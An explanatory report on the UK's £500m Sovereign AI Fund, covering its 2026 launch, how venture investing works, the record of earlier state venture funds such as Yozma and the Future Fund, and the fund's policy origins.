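# The UK's £500m Sovereign AI Fund: origins, launch in April 2026 and first investments

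## What the fund is and how venture investing works

On 16 April 2026 Liz Kendall, the UK's Technology Secretary, launched the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500m government fund that buys shares in young British AI companies. She spoke to investors, founders, researchers and policymakers at the King's Cross headquarters of Wayve, a London self-driving car company (Computer Weekly, *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research*). The fund began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Official texts also call it the Sovereign AI Unit, though strictly that is the name of the team that runs it. Besides investment, Kendall offered startups free time on the country's largest supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day, up to ten free visas for research staff, and payment of legal fees for any startup that wants to become a UK company (Kendall,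 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). The fund's website also lists awards and contracts of up to £10m (Sovereign AI, *Backing British AI Startups*).

### A few terms from AI

Training builds an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is using the finished model to get answers. A company pays for most of its training before it has anything to sell, while its inference costs grow as it gains customers. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Chatbots use foundation models trained on text, and some companies now train foundation models on biological data such as DNA sequences.

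Training and inference both run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. The fund offers each startup up to 1 million GPU hours, enough to run 1,000 GPUs for about six weeks. The hours come from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a publicly funded group of supercomputers that includes Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The University of Bristol described awards of that size on its own machine in *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

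"Sovereign AI" roughly means a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on, though people disagree about how much of that AI must be in domestic hands. When a House of Commons committee asked for the government's definition, Kendall (2025) replied in a letter that Britain should have "what it needs to become a global leader in AI". This is a loose test, because a country could lead in several kinds of AI and still rent most of what it uses from abroad. The fund's own *From investment to sovereignty* (Sovereign AI, 2026) is a little more specific. It proposes backing fields in which British companies could become indispensable to everyone else, rather than pursuing self-sufficiency across the whole industry. Kendall took the same position that June in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, where she rejected "isolationism".

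### Shares, rounds and prices

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell the shares years later for much more. The companies typically have no profit yet, and often no revenue, according to *Which type of equity finance is right for my business?*, a guide from the state-owned British Business Bank, which also invests in startups. Money paid for shares is called equity investment. It gives the investor part ownership of the company, which pays no interest on the money and does not have to repay it if the business fails.

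Private funds raise their money mainly from institutions such as pension funds, insurers and family offices (firms that manage the wealth of rich families). The *Performance Measurement Survey Report* (2025), published by the BVCA, the trade body for British private investment funds, describes the usual terms. The managers put in some of their own money and draw on the investors' money over several years, as they find companies to invest in. Investors first get their capital back, plus a minimum return of around 8% a year. The managers then take a share of the profit, known as carried interest, which is 20% in the BVCA's worked example.

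Startups sell their shares in stages called funding rounds. UK Private Capital's *Venture Capital in the UK* (2026) divides these by purpose: a seed round pays for a prototype, Series A and B for commercial production and the first real revenue, and Series C and later rounds for expansion abroad. For example, the venture firm Balderton first invested in the British startup Wayve at Series A in 2019 and co-led later rounds up to a $1.2bn Series D in February 2026, which valued the company at $8.6bn.

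Venture investors provide money in stages so that they can stop after a bad result. This can make it worthwhile to start projects that would lose money on average if funded all at once. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives an example. A project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 loses $10 on average. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%. A project that passes is worth $890 on average after its cost, so an investor gains on average if the test costs less than $89. A seed round pays for a test of this kind.

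Investors and founders price each round by agreeing what the company is worth before the new money arrives (the pre-money valuation). Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation, and the investor's share is the sum invested divided by the post-money valuation.

### £5m into a £50m company

Suppose the fund invests £5m in a company with a pre-money valuation of £45m. The company is now worth £50m, including the new cash, and the fund owns £5m/£50m, or 10%.

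The fund's 10% stake will probably shrink. When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of it, an effect called dilution. The Scottish government's *Selling shares in your business (equity finance)*, on mygov.scot, describes the simplest case, in which a sole owner who issues an equal shareholding to an investor drops from 100% to 50%. In the example, the company sells 20% of itself in its next round and 10% in the one after, at rising prices, and a larger firm then buys it for £500m.

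| Event | Company's value afterwards | New money | Fund's share | Value of fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund invests | £50m | £5m | 10% | £5m on paper |
| Next round | £125m | £25m | 8% | £10m on paper |
| Round after that | £300m | £30m | 7.2% | £21.6m on paper |
| Sale of the company | £500m | none | 7.2% | £36m in cash |

The fund owns a smaller percentage of the company after each round (10% × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2%), but its stake grows in value because later investors pay more per share. The fund gets back 7.2 times the £5m it invested. This assumes that all shares rank equally, though a company can issue classes of share with different rights.

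The dilution here is about normal. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) uses records from Carta, whose software tracks who owns what in startups. The median software company sold 18% of itself at both seed and Series A, 12% at Series B and a little under 10% at Series C. Selling 18% and then 12% in new rounds would also cut an existing 10% stake to 7.2%.

To stay at 10%, the fund would have to buy £2.5m of shares in the second round and £3m in the third. It would then have spent £10.5m and would collect £50m, a smaller multiple (4.8) on a larger sum. Investors value the chance to maintain their stake in a company that is doing well, and the fund has secured a right of first refusal on later investments in some of the startups it gives supercomputer time.

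The entry price matters just as much. If the fund had invested at a post-money valuation of £200m, its £5m would have bought 2.5%, and the same later rounds and sale would have returned £9m. Such a valuation is plausible in 2026. Walker put the 95th percentile of seed valuations at $200.4m in the second quarter, up from $72.2m a year earlier. The fund promises founders market terms, so it has to pay the market price when it competes for the most sought-after companies.

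The paper gains turn into cash only at an exit, when the company is sold or listed on a stock exchange. British exits are nearly always sales. Only three of the 213 exits in 2025 were listings, according to NatWest figures in Crowdfund Insider's *UK Venture Capital Shifts Toward AI as Funding Narrows to Proven Scale-Ups*. A sale can make the fund's two purposes conflict. The Treasury gets the same £36m whether the buyer is British or American, but a sale to an American firm could leave Britain more dependent on foreign AI, and a shareholder with 7.2% of the votes cannot block it by voting.

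### Few winners and a long wait

Most venture investments do badly. Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% of American startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and they produced about half of all the money returned. Many exits had no recorded price, so the researchers assumed values for them, but the result held under a wide range of assumptions. Evans's *In praise of failure* draws on a second dataset, covering 1985 to 2014, with similar results. About half of investments lost money, and the 6% of deals that returned at least ten times their cost made up 60% of total returns.

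A fund that invests £5m in each of twenty companies spends £100m. On the proportions above, eleven of them lose money and perhaps one returns more than five times its cost. If that one is the company that sold for £500m, the fund's £36m from the sale covers just over a third of the £100m, and the eight middling companies have to make up most of the rest. For one company to repay the full £100m from a 7.2% stake, it would have to sell for about £1.4bn. Venture investors therefore care more about how large a company could become than about how likely it is to survive.

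Even experienced investors seem unable to tell beforehand which companies will succeed. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large and successful venture firm had given companies when they first invested. The correlation between score and eventual return was only 0.1. The firm had chosen to back all of these companies, so its partners may still have been good at turning down hopeless ones. Some investors turned Google down, but in 1999 two venture firms put $12.5m each into it, and one of them, Sequoia, held a stake worth over $4bn by the time it sold in 2005.

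Evans adds that the best-performing funds had more losing deals than the others because they took more risk. A state fund with few failures might therefore be too cautious, even though its managers would find that record much easier to defend to a parliamentary committee.

The results also come slowly. Investors who exited UK venture-backed companies in 2025 had held them for seven years on average, according to UK Private Capital, and some investments last more than ten. A longer wait lowers the annual return, so making 7.2 times the money is a return of about 33% a year over seven years but 22% over ten. In the funds the BVCA surveyed, managers invested 78% of the capital in the first four years and paid back 70% of the money in years five to ten. If the Sovereign AI Fund follows that pattern, most of its cash will come back between about 2030 and 2035.

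Until then, outsiders can judge only by valuations. The British Business Bank's *UK Venture Capital Financial Returns 2025* (2025) shows how much of a fund's reported return can rest on them. UK funds that started investing between 2018 and 2023 had paid back 8p for each pound their investors had put in. Funds that started between 2002 and 2020, many of them old, had paid back only 69p, but their total return was £1.84 once the bank added the estimated value of shares they still held. The BVCA leaves funds younger than four years out of its main return figures because early returns are a poor guide to the final result. By that standard, any profit or loss quoted for the Sovereign AI Fund before 2030 deserves little weight.

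### When the investor is the state

The Sovereign AI Fund invests taxpayers' money using the methods of private venture capital. It chooses companies itself, whereas the British Business Bank typically puts money into private funds and lets their managers choose, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*. Kendall says an independent committee chooses the companies, free of political interference. Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, and answer to Parliament for it, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*.

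A private fund measures its success mainly by the return to its investors, but the government has set several other tests for this one. In *Sovereign AI Fund*, an answer to a question in Parliament, the junior technology minister Narayan (2026) said the government would judge value for money by how well the fund grows important AI companies and anchors them in the UK, draws in private capital and strengthens the wider industry, alongside the usual controls on public spending. A profit would not show that the fund had met any of these aims. If private investors would have funded the £50m company anyway, on the same terms, taxpayers would still collect their £36m, but the fund would have changed nothing about British AI. The fund could also lose money on a company that fails but still strengthen the industry, if the company had stayed in Britain and trained hundreds of engineers first.

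The fund's size limits what it can change. The British Business Bank's *Small Business Equity Tracker* reports that smaller British AI companies raised £5.4bn of equity in 2025, so the fund's entire £500m is less than a tenth of one year's investment.

Governments more often support young companies with grants, which the fund also makes, and take no shares in return. Had the company in the example received its £5m as a grant, its founders would have kept the 10%, and the public would have received nothing from the sale. The public's return on a grant has to come from jobs, taxes and research that other people can use. In the letter to the Commons committee, Kendall cited evidence that in the six years after a first research grant, a firm's employment grows by 21% and its turnover by 23%, relative to similar firms without support. These figures may overstate the effect of grants, because the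 firms that win them may have had better prospects to begin with. Grants suit work that many firms need but no single investor would pay for. The fund's first call for proposals, part of a £282m research offer, is for new datasets.

The UK government's press release for the launch, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, named seven startups. Only Callosum, which writes software to make different kinds of chip work together, got an equity investment. The other six got free GPU time on supercomputers, which works like a grant paid in kind. Taxpayers will own part of those companies only if the fund later buys shares in them.

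## Before 2025: what earlier state venture funds achieved

Governments were buying shares in startups long before 2026, with varied results. Israel's Yozma programme helped create a national venture industry, while Britain's pandemic Future Fund had lost about a third of its money by 2025. The programmes differed mainly in who chose the companies and in how much private investors stood to gain or lose alongside the state.

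### Letting private managers choose

In 1993 the Israeli government set aside $100m for Yozma (Hebrew for "initiative"). It put $80m into ten new private venture funds, about $8m in each, and invested the other $20m directly. Each fund had to bring in an established foreign investor and an Israeli financial institution, and the state supplied at most about 40% of the money. The private partners could buy out the government's share within five years, at cost plus interest and a small share of later profits, and eight of the ten funds used this option. The state therefore shared the losses if a fund did badly, but its partners could keep most of the gain if it did well.

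A year earlier, Israel had tried the opposite incentive with its Inbal programme, which guaranteed 70% of the money in venture funds on the Tel Aviv stock exchange. The guarantee limited investors' losses but did not raise the reward for success, and the funds achieved little.

A decade after Yozma's launch, its ten original groups managed $2.9bn, a common measure of its success that the Harvard economist Josh Lerner gives in *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009). Yozma was not solely responsible, because the 1990s also brought a worldwide technology boom and hundreds of thousands of immigrants from the former Soviet Union, many of them engineers. The state did not grow rich from Yozma, since it had signed away most of its upside in advance. A new state fund in Britain does not need to create a venture capital industry, as UK Private Capital already counts 9,100 British businesses with venture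 backing.

The closest British equivalent is British Patient Capital, which the British Business Bank launched in June 2018. It mostly invests in private venture funds and sometimes buys shares alongside them. By March 2024 it had 44 fund managers and, through them, stakes in 1,350 companies, according to the British Business Bank's *Full Year Results for the period ending 31 March 2024* (2024). Its main programme was worth £1.38 for each pound paid in, counting cash returned and the estimated value of remaining holdings. The programme's internal rate of return, an annual rate that accounts for the timing of payments in and out, was 12.5%.

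That rate had been 32.9% in March 2022 (UKTN, 2022), before technology valuations fell. The programme would have looked exceptional at that peak, but a return of 12.5% looks ordinary for venture capital. UK venture funds as a whole have returned 13% a year over ten years, according to UK Private Capital's 2026 figures, though the two figures cover different periods.

A decent return does not show that the public money changed anything. In a survey for an independent evaluation, summarised by the British Business Bank (2023), 25% of the companies said their growth would not have happened without British Patient Capital's finance, and another 50% said it would have taken longer. The British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital Interim Evaluation report infographic* also gives the evaluation's estimate that the companies' pre-money valuations were £60m higher on average than they would otherwise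 have been. The bank counts this as a benefit. The companies may have become more valuable, but having more money available to invest in the same companies would also push up their valuations.

### Investing for the security services

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as an independent non-profit company, with a first budget of about $28m. It has typically invested between $500,000 and $3m in a startup, alongside larger private investors. Much of the money pays for adapting the startup's product to the needs of intelligence agencies. Its most famous investment was in Keyhole, a mapping company whose software became Google Earth after Google bought the company in 2004.

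In-Q-Tel's main test is whether the agencies use what it finds. In 2001, an outside panel approved of the model but worried that the CIA was slow to adopt the products. Any state investor that also hopes to be a customer may have this problem, because its investment staff rarely control the departments that buy software.

In-Q-Tel's financial record is hard to judge from outside. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that it had made about 325 investments and kept more than 100 of them secret. Nearly half of its trustees had a financial connection to a company it had funded. Independence can keep politicians out of individual deals, but it leaves the decisions to people who know the industry well and tend to have money in it.

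Britain copied parts of this model in 2018 with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which later invested alongside the Sovereign AI Fund. The government and the British Business Bank started it with up to £85m for technologies with both civilian and security uses. It offers a precedent for the Sovereign AI Fund's structure, but ministers have released little about how its investments have performed.

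### The Future Fund and other direct investments

The Future Fund was much larger, and its losses are public. Between May 2020 and January 2021 the government lent £1.14bn to 1,190 companies, an average of just under £1m each. The loans could convert into shares, usually when the company next raised money. Private investors had to at least match the state's contribution, as FF News explains.

Any company that met the published rules and found matching money could apply, and the government did not pick these companies on their prospects. The match could come from existing shareholders trying to rescue their own investment, and the companies with the best access to private money had the least reason to apply. The scheme therefore had private co-investors but lacked the careful selection they ought to bring.

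The table compares the British Business Bank's *Future Fund Portfolio Overview* for December 2024 with its June 2026 edition. The pound figures are the amounts originally lent, so the cash exits may have brought in more or less than shown.

| State of the investment | December 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Still a loan | 117 (£99m) | 20 (£16m) |
| Shares held | 680 (£689m) | 645 (£644m) |
| Sold for cash | 86 (£88m) | 124 (£137m) |
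| Insolvent | 309 (£261m) | 408 (£340m) |

By June 2026, 34% of the Future Fund's investments had ended in insolvency. That is not unusual for venture capital, where about half of investments lose money. A private fund expects a few very large winners to make up for the failures, but by 2025 the Future Fund had too few. Bloomberg Law's *UK Taxpayers Lose £400 Million on Covid Startup Rescue Fund* (2025) put the remaining portfolio at £609m in March 2025 and the income and sale proceeds collected at £128m. Together these come to 65p for each pound lent. That figure could still rise, because big winners can take a long time to sell, though the portfolio had been valued at £799m a year earlier.

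Suspected fraud explains part of the loss. The Department for Business and Trade identified it in investments of £79.5m, or 7% of the money, and valued them at nothing. The head of the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, qualified his audit opinion as a result, according to the office's *Department for Business and Trade accounts 2024-25*. Even without those cases, the scheme would have been about £320m short.

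The government set up the Future Fund to keep companies alive, and it may have done better at that. In a survey by the consultancy RSM, 70% of recipients said they would have closed within 12 to 36 months without the money, according to the British Business Bank's *Future Fund was critical for business survival finds independent assessment*. Recipients had a reason to speak well of a scheme that funded them, though, and some might have found other money without it. According to the evaluation, it was too early to assess the return on the investment.

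According to the June 2026 list of holdings, the Future Fund owns shares in CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. The bank explains that it can acquire stakes when a buyer pays for one of its portfolio companies in shares. This bears on sovereignty because a British state fund can become a small shareholder in a foreign AI company without having chosen to invest in it.

Choosing companies individually does not remove the risk. The Scottish National Investment Bank, which the Scottish government owns, had 53 investees after five years. In 2025/26 it made a net loss of £138m, and the failure of three early investments accounted for £65m of losses (Scottish National Investment Bank, 2026). With so few holdings, a few bad choices can greatly affect a year's result.

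### Evidence from many countries

The effect of a single fund is hard to measure because nobody can observe, for example, how Israel would have fared in the 1990s without Yozma. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann, 2015) compares roughly 20,000 companies in 25 countries, grouped by whether their venture money came from private funds, government-sponsored funds or both.

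Companies with both government and private investors raised more than those with only private investors, and far more than those with only government ones. They were also more likely to be sold or listed on a stock market, and the extra money accounted for most of this difference. Markets with more government venture capital had more venture-funded companies overall, which suggests that public money mostly added to private money instead of replacing it.

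In a 2010 draft of the study, companies did better with a moderate share of government money but worse with a large one, and the harm came mainly when private money was plentiful. The benefit also appeared only for funds that governments supported without owning outright. The Sovereign AI Fund belongs wholly to the state and started when investors were already keen on AI. But if it takes small stakes alongside private investors, it will be investing in the way the study linked with success. The researchers changed their emphasis before publication, so neither point is strong evidence.

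All such comparisons suffer from selection bias, because companies that win state money differ from those that do not, often in ways not recorded in the data. Suppose a state fund picks the 20 most promising of 100 applicants, and those 20 would succeed 40% of the time without help, against 10% for the rest. The fund's companies will succeed four times as often as the others even if its money has no effect. A rescue scheme, by contrast, may attract weaker companies and so look less effective than it is.

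Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) uses a cleaner comparison. The US Department of Energy ranks applicants for research grants, and Howell compared companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should be nearly alike. An early grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. Researchers can rarely test state venture funds this way, because the funds negotiate deals one at a time and do not publish a ranking of the companies they turned down.

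Public money can also drive private money away. Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh's *Crowding Out Private Equity* (2006) examines Canadian venture funds whose investors received generous tax credits. The subsidy let these funds pay more for shares than private rivals could afford, so private investors held back, and the total supply of venture capital may even have fallen. This risk is the main argument for making a state fund invest on the same terms as private investors.

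Lerner blames most failed programmes on officials who misread the market or on well-connected people who steer the money to themselves. Some governments also spread too little money over too many places, while others put in more than the good companies could use. He therefore favours funds that match money from private investors, who have their own savings or reputations at stake, and managers who work at arm's length from ministers. Yozma fits this advice well. The Future Fund shows that matching private money can fail to screen out weak companies, and In-Q-Tel's trustees show that managers at arm's length from ministers can still have other conflicts of interest.

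### Britain's shortage of later-stage money

The main argument for another British state fund is that the country starts companies well but fails to finance their growth. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee, only 391 companies raised a Series A round in 2024, or one in 14 of those with seed funding. The witness accepted that not all seed-funded companies should get that far, and a low rate is partly to be expected because most startups fail.

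The BVCA's *Written evidence from British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association* cites a 2024 finding that US companies receive 1.4 times more funding than British ones at the late venture stage. It also reports that British companies often turn to investors in the US and elsewhere from Series B onwards.

Britain's pension funds manage £3tn, according to Wired-Gov's *MPs call for radical overhaul of Britain's investment system* (2026), but they put less than 5% of their money into UK shares, down from 50% in 1997, according to the trade association techUK. The state has been making up some of the shortfall. The British Business Bank's direct investments rose from £75m to £188m in 2025/26, and the bank expects more than £400m the year after (British Business Bank, 2026). Before a UK parliamentary committee, one of the bank's own witnesses questioned how far a government institution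 should be the largest investor in such a market.

Companies that cannot raise enough at home may sell or move. An American buyer bought Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing company, for $1bn in 2025. A parliamentarian whose committee had been studying the problem cited the sale as an example in Parallel Parliament's *Autumn Budget 2025 Debate* (2025), saying that some research would stay in Britain while the benefits and finance went to the US. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said that American investors often ask British companies to "lift and shift" across the Atlantic in return for investment.

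The investment minister, Lord Stockwood, disagreed with Byrne's diagnosis at that hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Financing the real economy* (2025). He said that in 30 years of building companies he had "never seen a good business not get funded." In his view, founders go to America mainly for customers, in a market he put at five times the size of Britain's. Irene Graham, chief executive of the ScaleUp Institute, also ranked access to markets first and talent second, ahead of funding, among the main problems for fast-growing companies.

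Stockwood was drawing on personal experience, and successful founders meet few of the companies that never got funded. UK venture funds have returned 13% a year, against 5.3% for the FTSE All-Share Index. Venture returns would be low if Britain had plenty of money and too few strong companies, because investors would bid up prices. However, much of the venture return is still unrealised, and an average cannot show whether the largest funding rounds lack money.

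By July 2026 Stockwood had accepted, in a co-signed government letter, that "access to domestic capital is a particular challenge" for later-stage companies. The letter is reproduced in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026). This is compatible with the earlier testimony, in which the minister distinguished between a shortage of capital and a shortage of British capital. A company can raise all it needs from American investors and still leave Britain with little control over its technology. More British money would help with that, but a minority shareholder in London gives a company little reason to stay if it is leaving to find customers. A large contract from a British buyer might do more to keep it in Britain.

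## January 2025 to March 2026: from a recommendation to a £500m fund

The idea for the fund came from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the state's funder of high-risk research. In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government asked him for a plan to take greater advantage of AI. The government published the resulting *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. The last of its 50 recommendations was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI.

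### Recommendation 50

Clifford wanted Britain to have "national champions", meaning companies that build the most capable AI systems. He argued that the leading firms were too far ahead for private investors alone to pay for a new challenger, especially in the next two to three years. He wrote that Britain had to be an AI maker and not just an AI taker, and ministers reused the phrase at the fund's launch.

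His argument is only partly convincing. Wayve's $1.2bn round in February 2026 suggests that private investors will back a British AI company on a large scale. But Wayve makes driving systems, so its success is weak evidence of whether anyone would fund a British rival to the big American chatbot developers.

Clifford's models for the unit were Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. The Japanese ministry sheltered domestic firms and steered money and foreign technology towards them, while the Singaporean board mostly courted foreign manufacturers. Clifford's plan allowed for both approaches: the unit could back British startups or form partnerships with companies already at the frontier, most of them foreign-owned. Its mandate was to maximise "the UK's stake in frontier AI", which could mean ownership, jobs or influence.

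The proposed unit would decide which areas of AI research mattered most and make "concentrated bets" on them. It could join funding rounds, set up joint ventures, create new companies or promise to buy a product before it existed. It would also find sites for data centres, open up valuable state-owned data, persuade founders to move to Britain and introduce companies to the security services. In exchange, the public would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. The recommendation did not include a budget.

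The government agreed to the recommendation the same day, but in narrower terms. DSIT's response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), promised a new "function" that would help companies with computing capacity, data, recruitment from abroad and contacts in national security. The list was not meant to be complete, but it left out direct investment, which Clifford had put first. Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, also mentioned only compute, data and talent in his statement to MPs, UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). He said the team would have "the agility of the Vaccines Task Force", which had ordered Covid-19 vaccines before trials showed which ones worked. DSIT promised further details by spring.

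### Up to £500m over four years

In June 2025, HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025*, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead, gave DSIT about £2bn for AI from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Up to £500m of this was for a Sovereign AI Unit that would work with the British Business Bank to support "national AI champions". Most of the rest was for computing, and £240m was for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

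Spread evenly, £500m over four years is £125m a year. The first of those financial years began in April 2026, about two weeks before Kendall launched the fund, which helps to explain why it did not open sooner.

The Treasury had its own reason to favour a fund that buys shares. A £5m grant leaves the government £5m worse off on paper, but £5m of shares is an asset that its borrowing rules now recognise, so buying them does less harm to the measured public finances. The Treasury requires such investments to produce either a financial return or "a clear benefit for taxpayers". An investment that loses money could meet the second condition if ministers can point to some other gain.

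### Grants before shares

The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) dates the unit's creation within DSIT to 2025, so the team already existed when Kendall launched the fund in April 2026. In its first year the unit supported datasets, researchers and computing, but bought no shares.

Its largest early award was up to £8m for OpenBind, a drug-discovery project. AI models can learn to predict which molecules will attach to a protein, the first step for many drugs, but they need measured examples, which OpenBind is meant to supply. The work takes place at Diamond Light Source, a national research facility in Oxfordshire that uses intense X-rays to reveal the structure of molecules. Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium* (2025) announced the award on 10 June, the day before the Spending Review.

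The UK government's *UK to become world leader in drug discovery* claimed that the project could cut the cost of developing drugs by as much as £100bn. A dataset could contribute to that saving but could hardly produce it alone, because much of the cost of a new drug comes from clinical trials. It is also unclear how much of the benefit would stay in Britain. If the consortium publishes its data openly, as its name suggests, American companies can use it as easily as British ones.

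The unit also put up to £5m into expanding Encode, a fellowship that places AI researchers in science laboratories for a year. The venture firm Pillar VC (2025) runs the fellowship with support from ARIA (2025), which described the money as additional funding. Fellowships can bring skilled people to Britain, but they give the state no claim on any company that a fellow later starts. The unit also gave supercomputer time to MACE, a University of Cambridge model that simulates how atoms behave in materials.

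A separate competition offered companies much smaller sums. Innovate UK, the agency that gives research grants to businesses, put up at least £1.6m of its own money for early tests of AI technologies that might support "the UK's AI sovereignty objectives". Under the rules of Innovate UK's *Sovereign AI* competition:

- each project had to cost between £50,000 and £120,000 and last one to three months;
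- the grant covered up to 70% of the cost for a small company, 60% for a medium-sized one and 50% for a large one;
- all the work had to take place in the UK between 1 January and 31 March 2026.

A small company could therefore receive at most £84,000. If every winner were a small company funded at the maximum rate, £1.6m would pay for 19 projects of the largest size or 45 of the smallest. Innovate UK told applicants that about one in four might succeed, based on similar competitions.

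The themes ranged from new kinds of AI model to materials, health, defence and chip design. Companies could test a single component on simulated data, and only had to show that their technology could grow in principle. This is a sensible use of small grants, which, like a seed round, pay for a cheap first test. The competition did less to promote sovereignty, because any business registered in the UK could apply, which would include the British arm of a foreign group. Winners had to intend to exploit the results "from or in the UK".

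### A chair from venture capital

Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. On 20 November her department named James Wise, a partner at the London venture firm Balderton Capital, chair of the unit. Wise promised "a new type of government fund" in the UK government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. He said it would be the first choice for founders and make "a meaningful return for the British taxpayer". Ten months earlier, the government's list of ways to help AI companies did not include investment.

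According to TechRound's *UK Government Launch Sovereign AI Unit*, Wise stayed on as a partner at Balderton. This created a risk of conflicts of interest like those at In-Q-Tel.

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, also from November, said the unit would prioritise companies that use AI in scientific research. Clifford had already called the field especially promising because Britain had the researchers and valuable public data. The field also suited a modest budget, since a company can lead in specialised scientific models without spending as much on computing as the largest AI developers.

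### The £100m promise to buy British chips

On the same day, the government promised up to £100m to buy AI hardware from British startups. This was an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets a set standard. techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal package* listed it separately from the unit's £500m, although Clifford had suggested such commitments as one of the unit's tools.

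The commitment is meant to help chip startups raise private money. A startup has to spend heavily on design before it can sell anything, and investors hesitate to fund that work without knowing that anyone will buy the chip. An early promise from a large customer removes some of that doubt, and the company can show it to investors to raise the money to develop the chip. The government buys the chip if it passes the test and otherwise pays nothing.

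Suppose a startup needs £40m to develop a chip that has a one in four chance of meeting the standard. If it succeeds, the company expects to make £120m from private customers after production costs. The average payoff is £30m, less than the development cost, so investors would refuse. If the government promises to buy £100m of the chips if they pass, £50m of which would be profit, the average payoff rises to a quarter of £170m, or £42.5m, and the project is just worth funding. Taxpayers have a three in four chance of spending nothing, and they pay the £100m only if they get working hardware.

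The standard will be hard to set. Kendall told the Commons science committee that the government would buy the products "once they reach a high-performance benchmark", but her letter did not say what that benchmark was. The state will buy poor chips if it is too low, and no startup will try if it is too high. It also has to hold for years while the established chipmakers keep improving their products, so a chip that passes could already be out of date.

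Investors must also believe the government's promise. In November 2025 it was still subject to due diligence, and a promise that the government might withdraw does little to help a company raise £40m. Even a firm promise would help only companies that can raise the development money elsewhere, because the government pays at the end.

The £100m is also small for this market. The government expected its AI Growth Zones, areas where it speeds up planning and power connections for data centres, to hold billions of pounds' worth of hardware. The larger benefit would come if private data centres followed the government's example. That could reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology more than many small shareholdings would, because almost all AI now runs on chips designed abroad. In August 2026 the fund offered to be an early customer for other kinds of AI too, through the UK government's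 *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

### Was any of the £500m new in 2026?

DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), came out in January and counted 38 of Clifford's 50 actions as met. It listed the unit, backed by "up to £500 million", among the year's achievements, but also listed getting it into operation as work still to do. The next phase would start in April.

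On 17 March the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced what the government called a record £2.5bn for AI and quantum computing. About £2bn was for quantum technology, including up to £1bn to buy quantum computers. The other £500m was the Sovereign AI Fund. The government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic 'big choices'* described the whole package as "new investment".

This was wrong in the fund's case, because the Treasury had committed the same sum nine months earlier. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the commitment the same day.

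| Date | Occasion | Money for the unit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Spending Review | up to £500m |
| November 2025 | Wise's appointment | almost £500m |
| January 2026 | Progress report | up to £500m |
| March 2026 | AI and quantum package | £500m |
| April 2026 | Launch of the fund | £500m |

At most, ministers changed a maximum amount to a firm one. Adding up the announcements would count the same money several times.

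In June 2025, it was unclear whether the £500m would add to public spending on science and technology. DSIT's capital budget, which pays for research and investment, was due to grow by an average of only 0.5% a year after inflation between 2025-26 and 2029-30. The unit's money was new for AI companies, but with the budget growing so slowly, it would leave less for DSIT's other spending.

The supercomputer time in the launch offer is probably on top of the £500m, because the Treasury funded the expansion of the AI Research Resource separately.

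### From national champions to small stakes

The fund that opened in April 2026 kept much of Clifford's list, including direct investment, computing, data and help with recruitment. The main change was in scale. The fund typically invests £1m to £10m in equity in early or growth-stage companies, according to DSIT's *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*. A £10m investment would have been about 1% of Wayve's latest round. If the fund spent all £500m in £10m stakes, it would own small parts of 50 companies rather than large parts of a few.

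The fund may have much less than £500m to invest in shares. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* could grow to £160m over the four years, subject to approvals. If that money comes out of the same budget, about £340m would be left for shares and everything else.

Small stakes also make it less likely that the public will gain influence over frontier AI as well as profit, as Clifford proposed. Owning a few per cent of a startup gives the government no say over the large developers whose models most people use. The joint ventures and partnerships with frontier companies that Clifford proposed might have given the government more influence, though those companies would have had little need of its money.

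The British Business Bank's role shrank as well. In June 2025 the plan was for the unit to work with the bank, but by January 2026 DSIT planned to run the unit itself. This gave the unit more freedom to combine buying shares with providing computing and visas. It also meant that DSIT, which had much less experience than the bank of owning shares in startups, would have to build an investment team.

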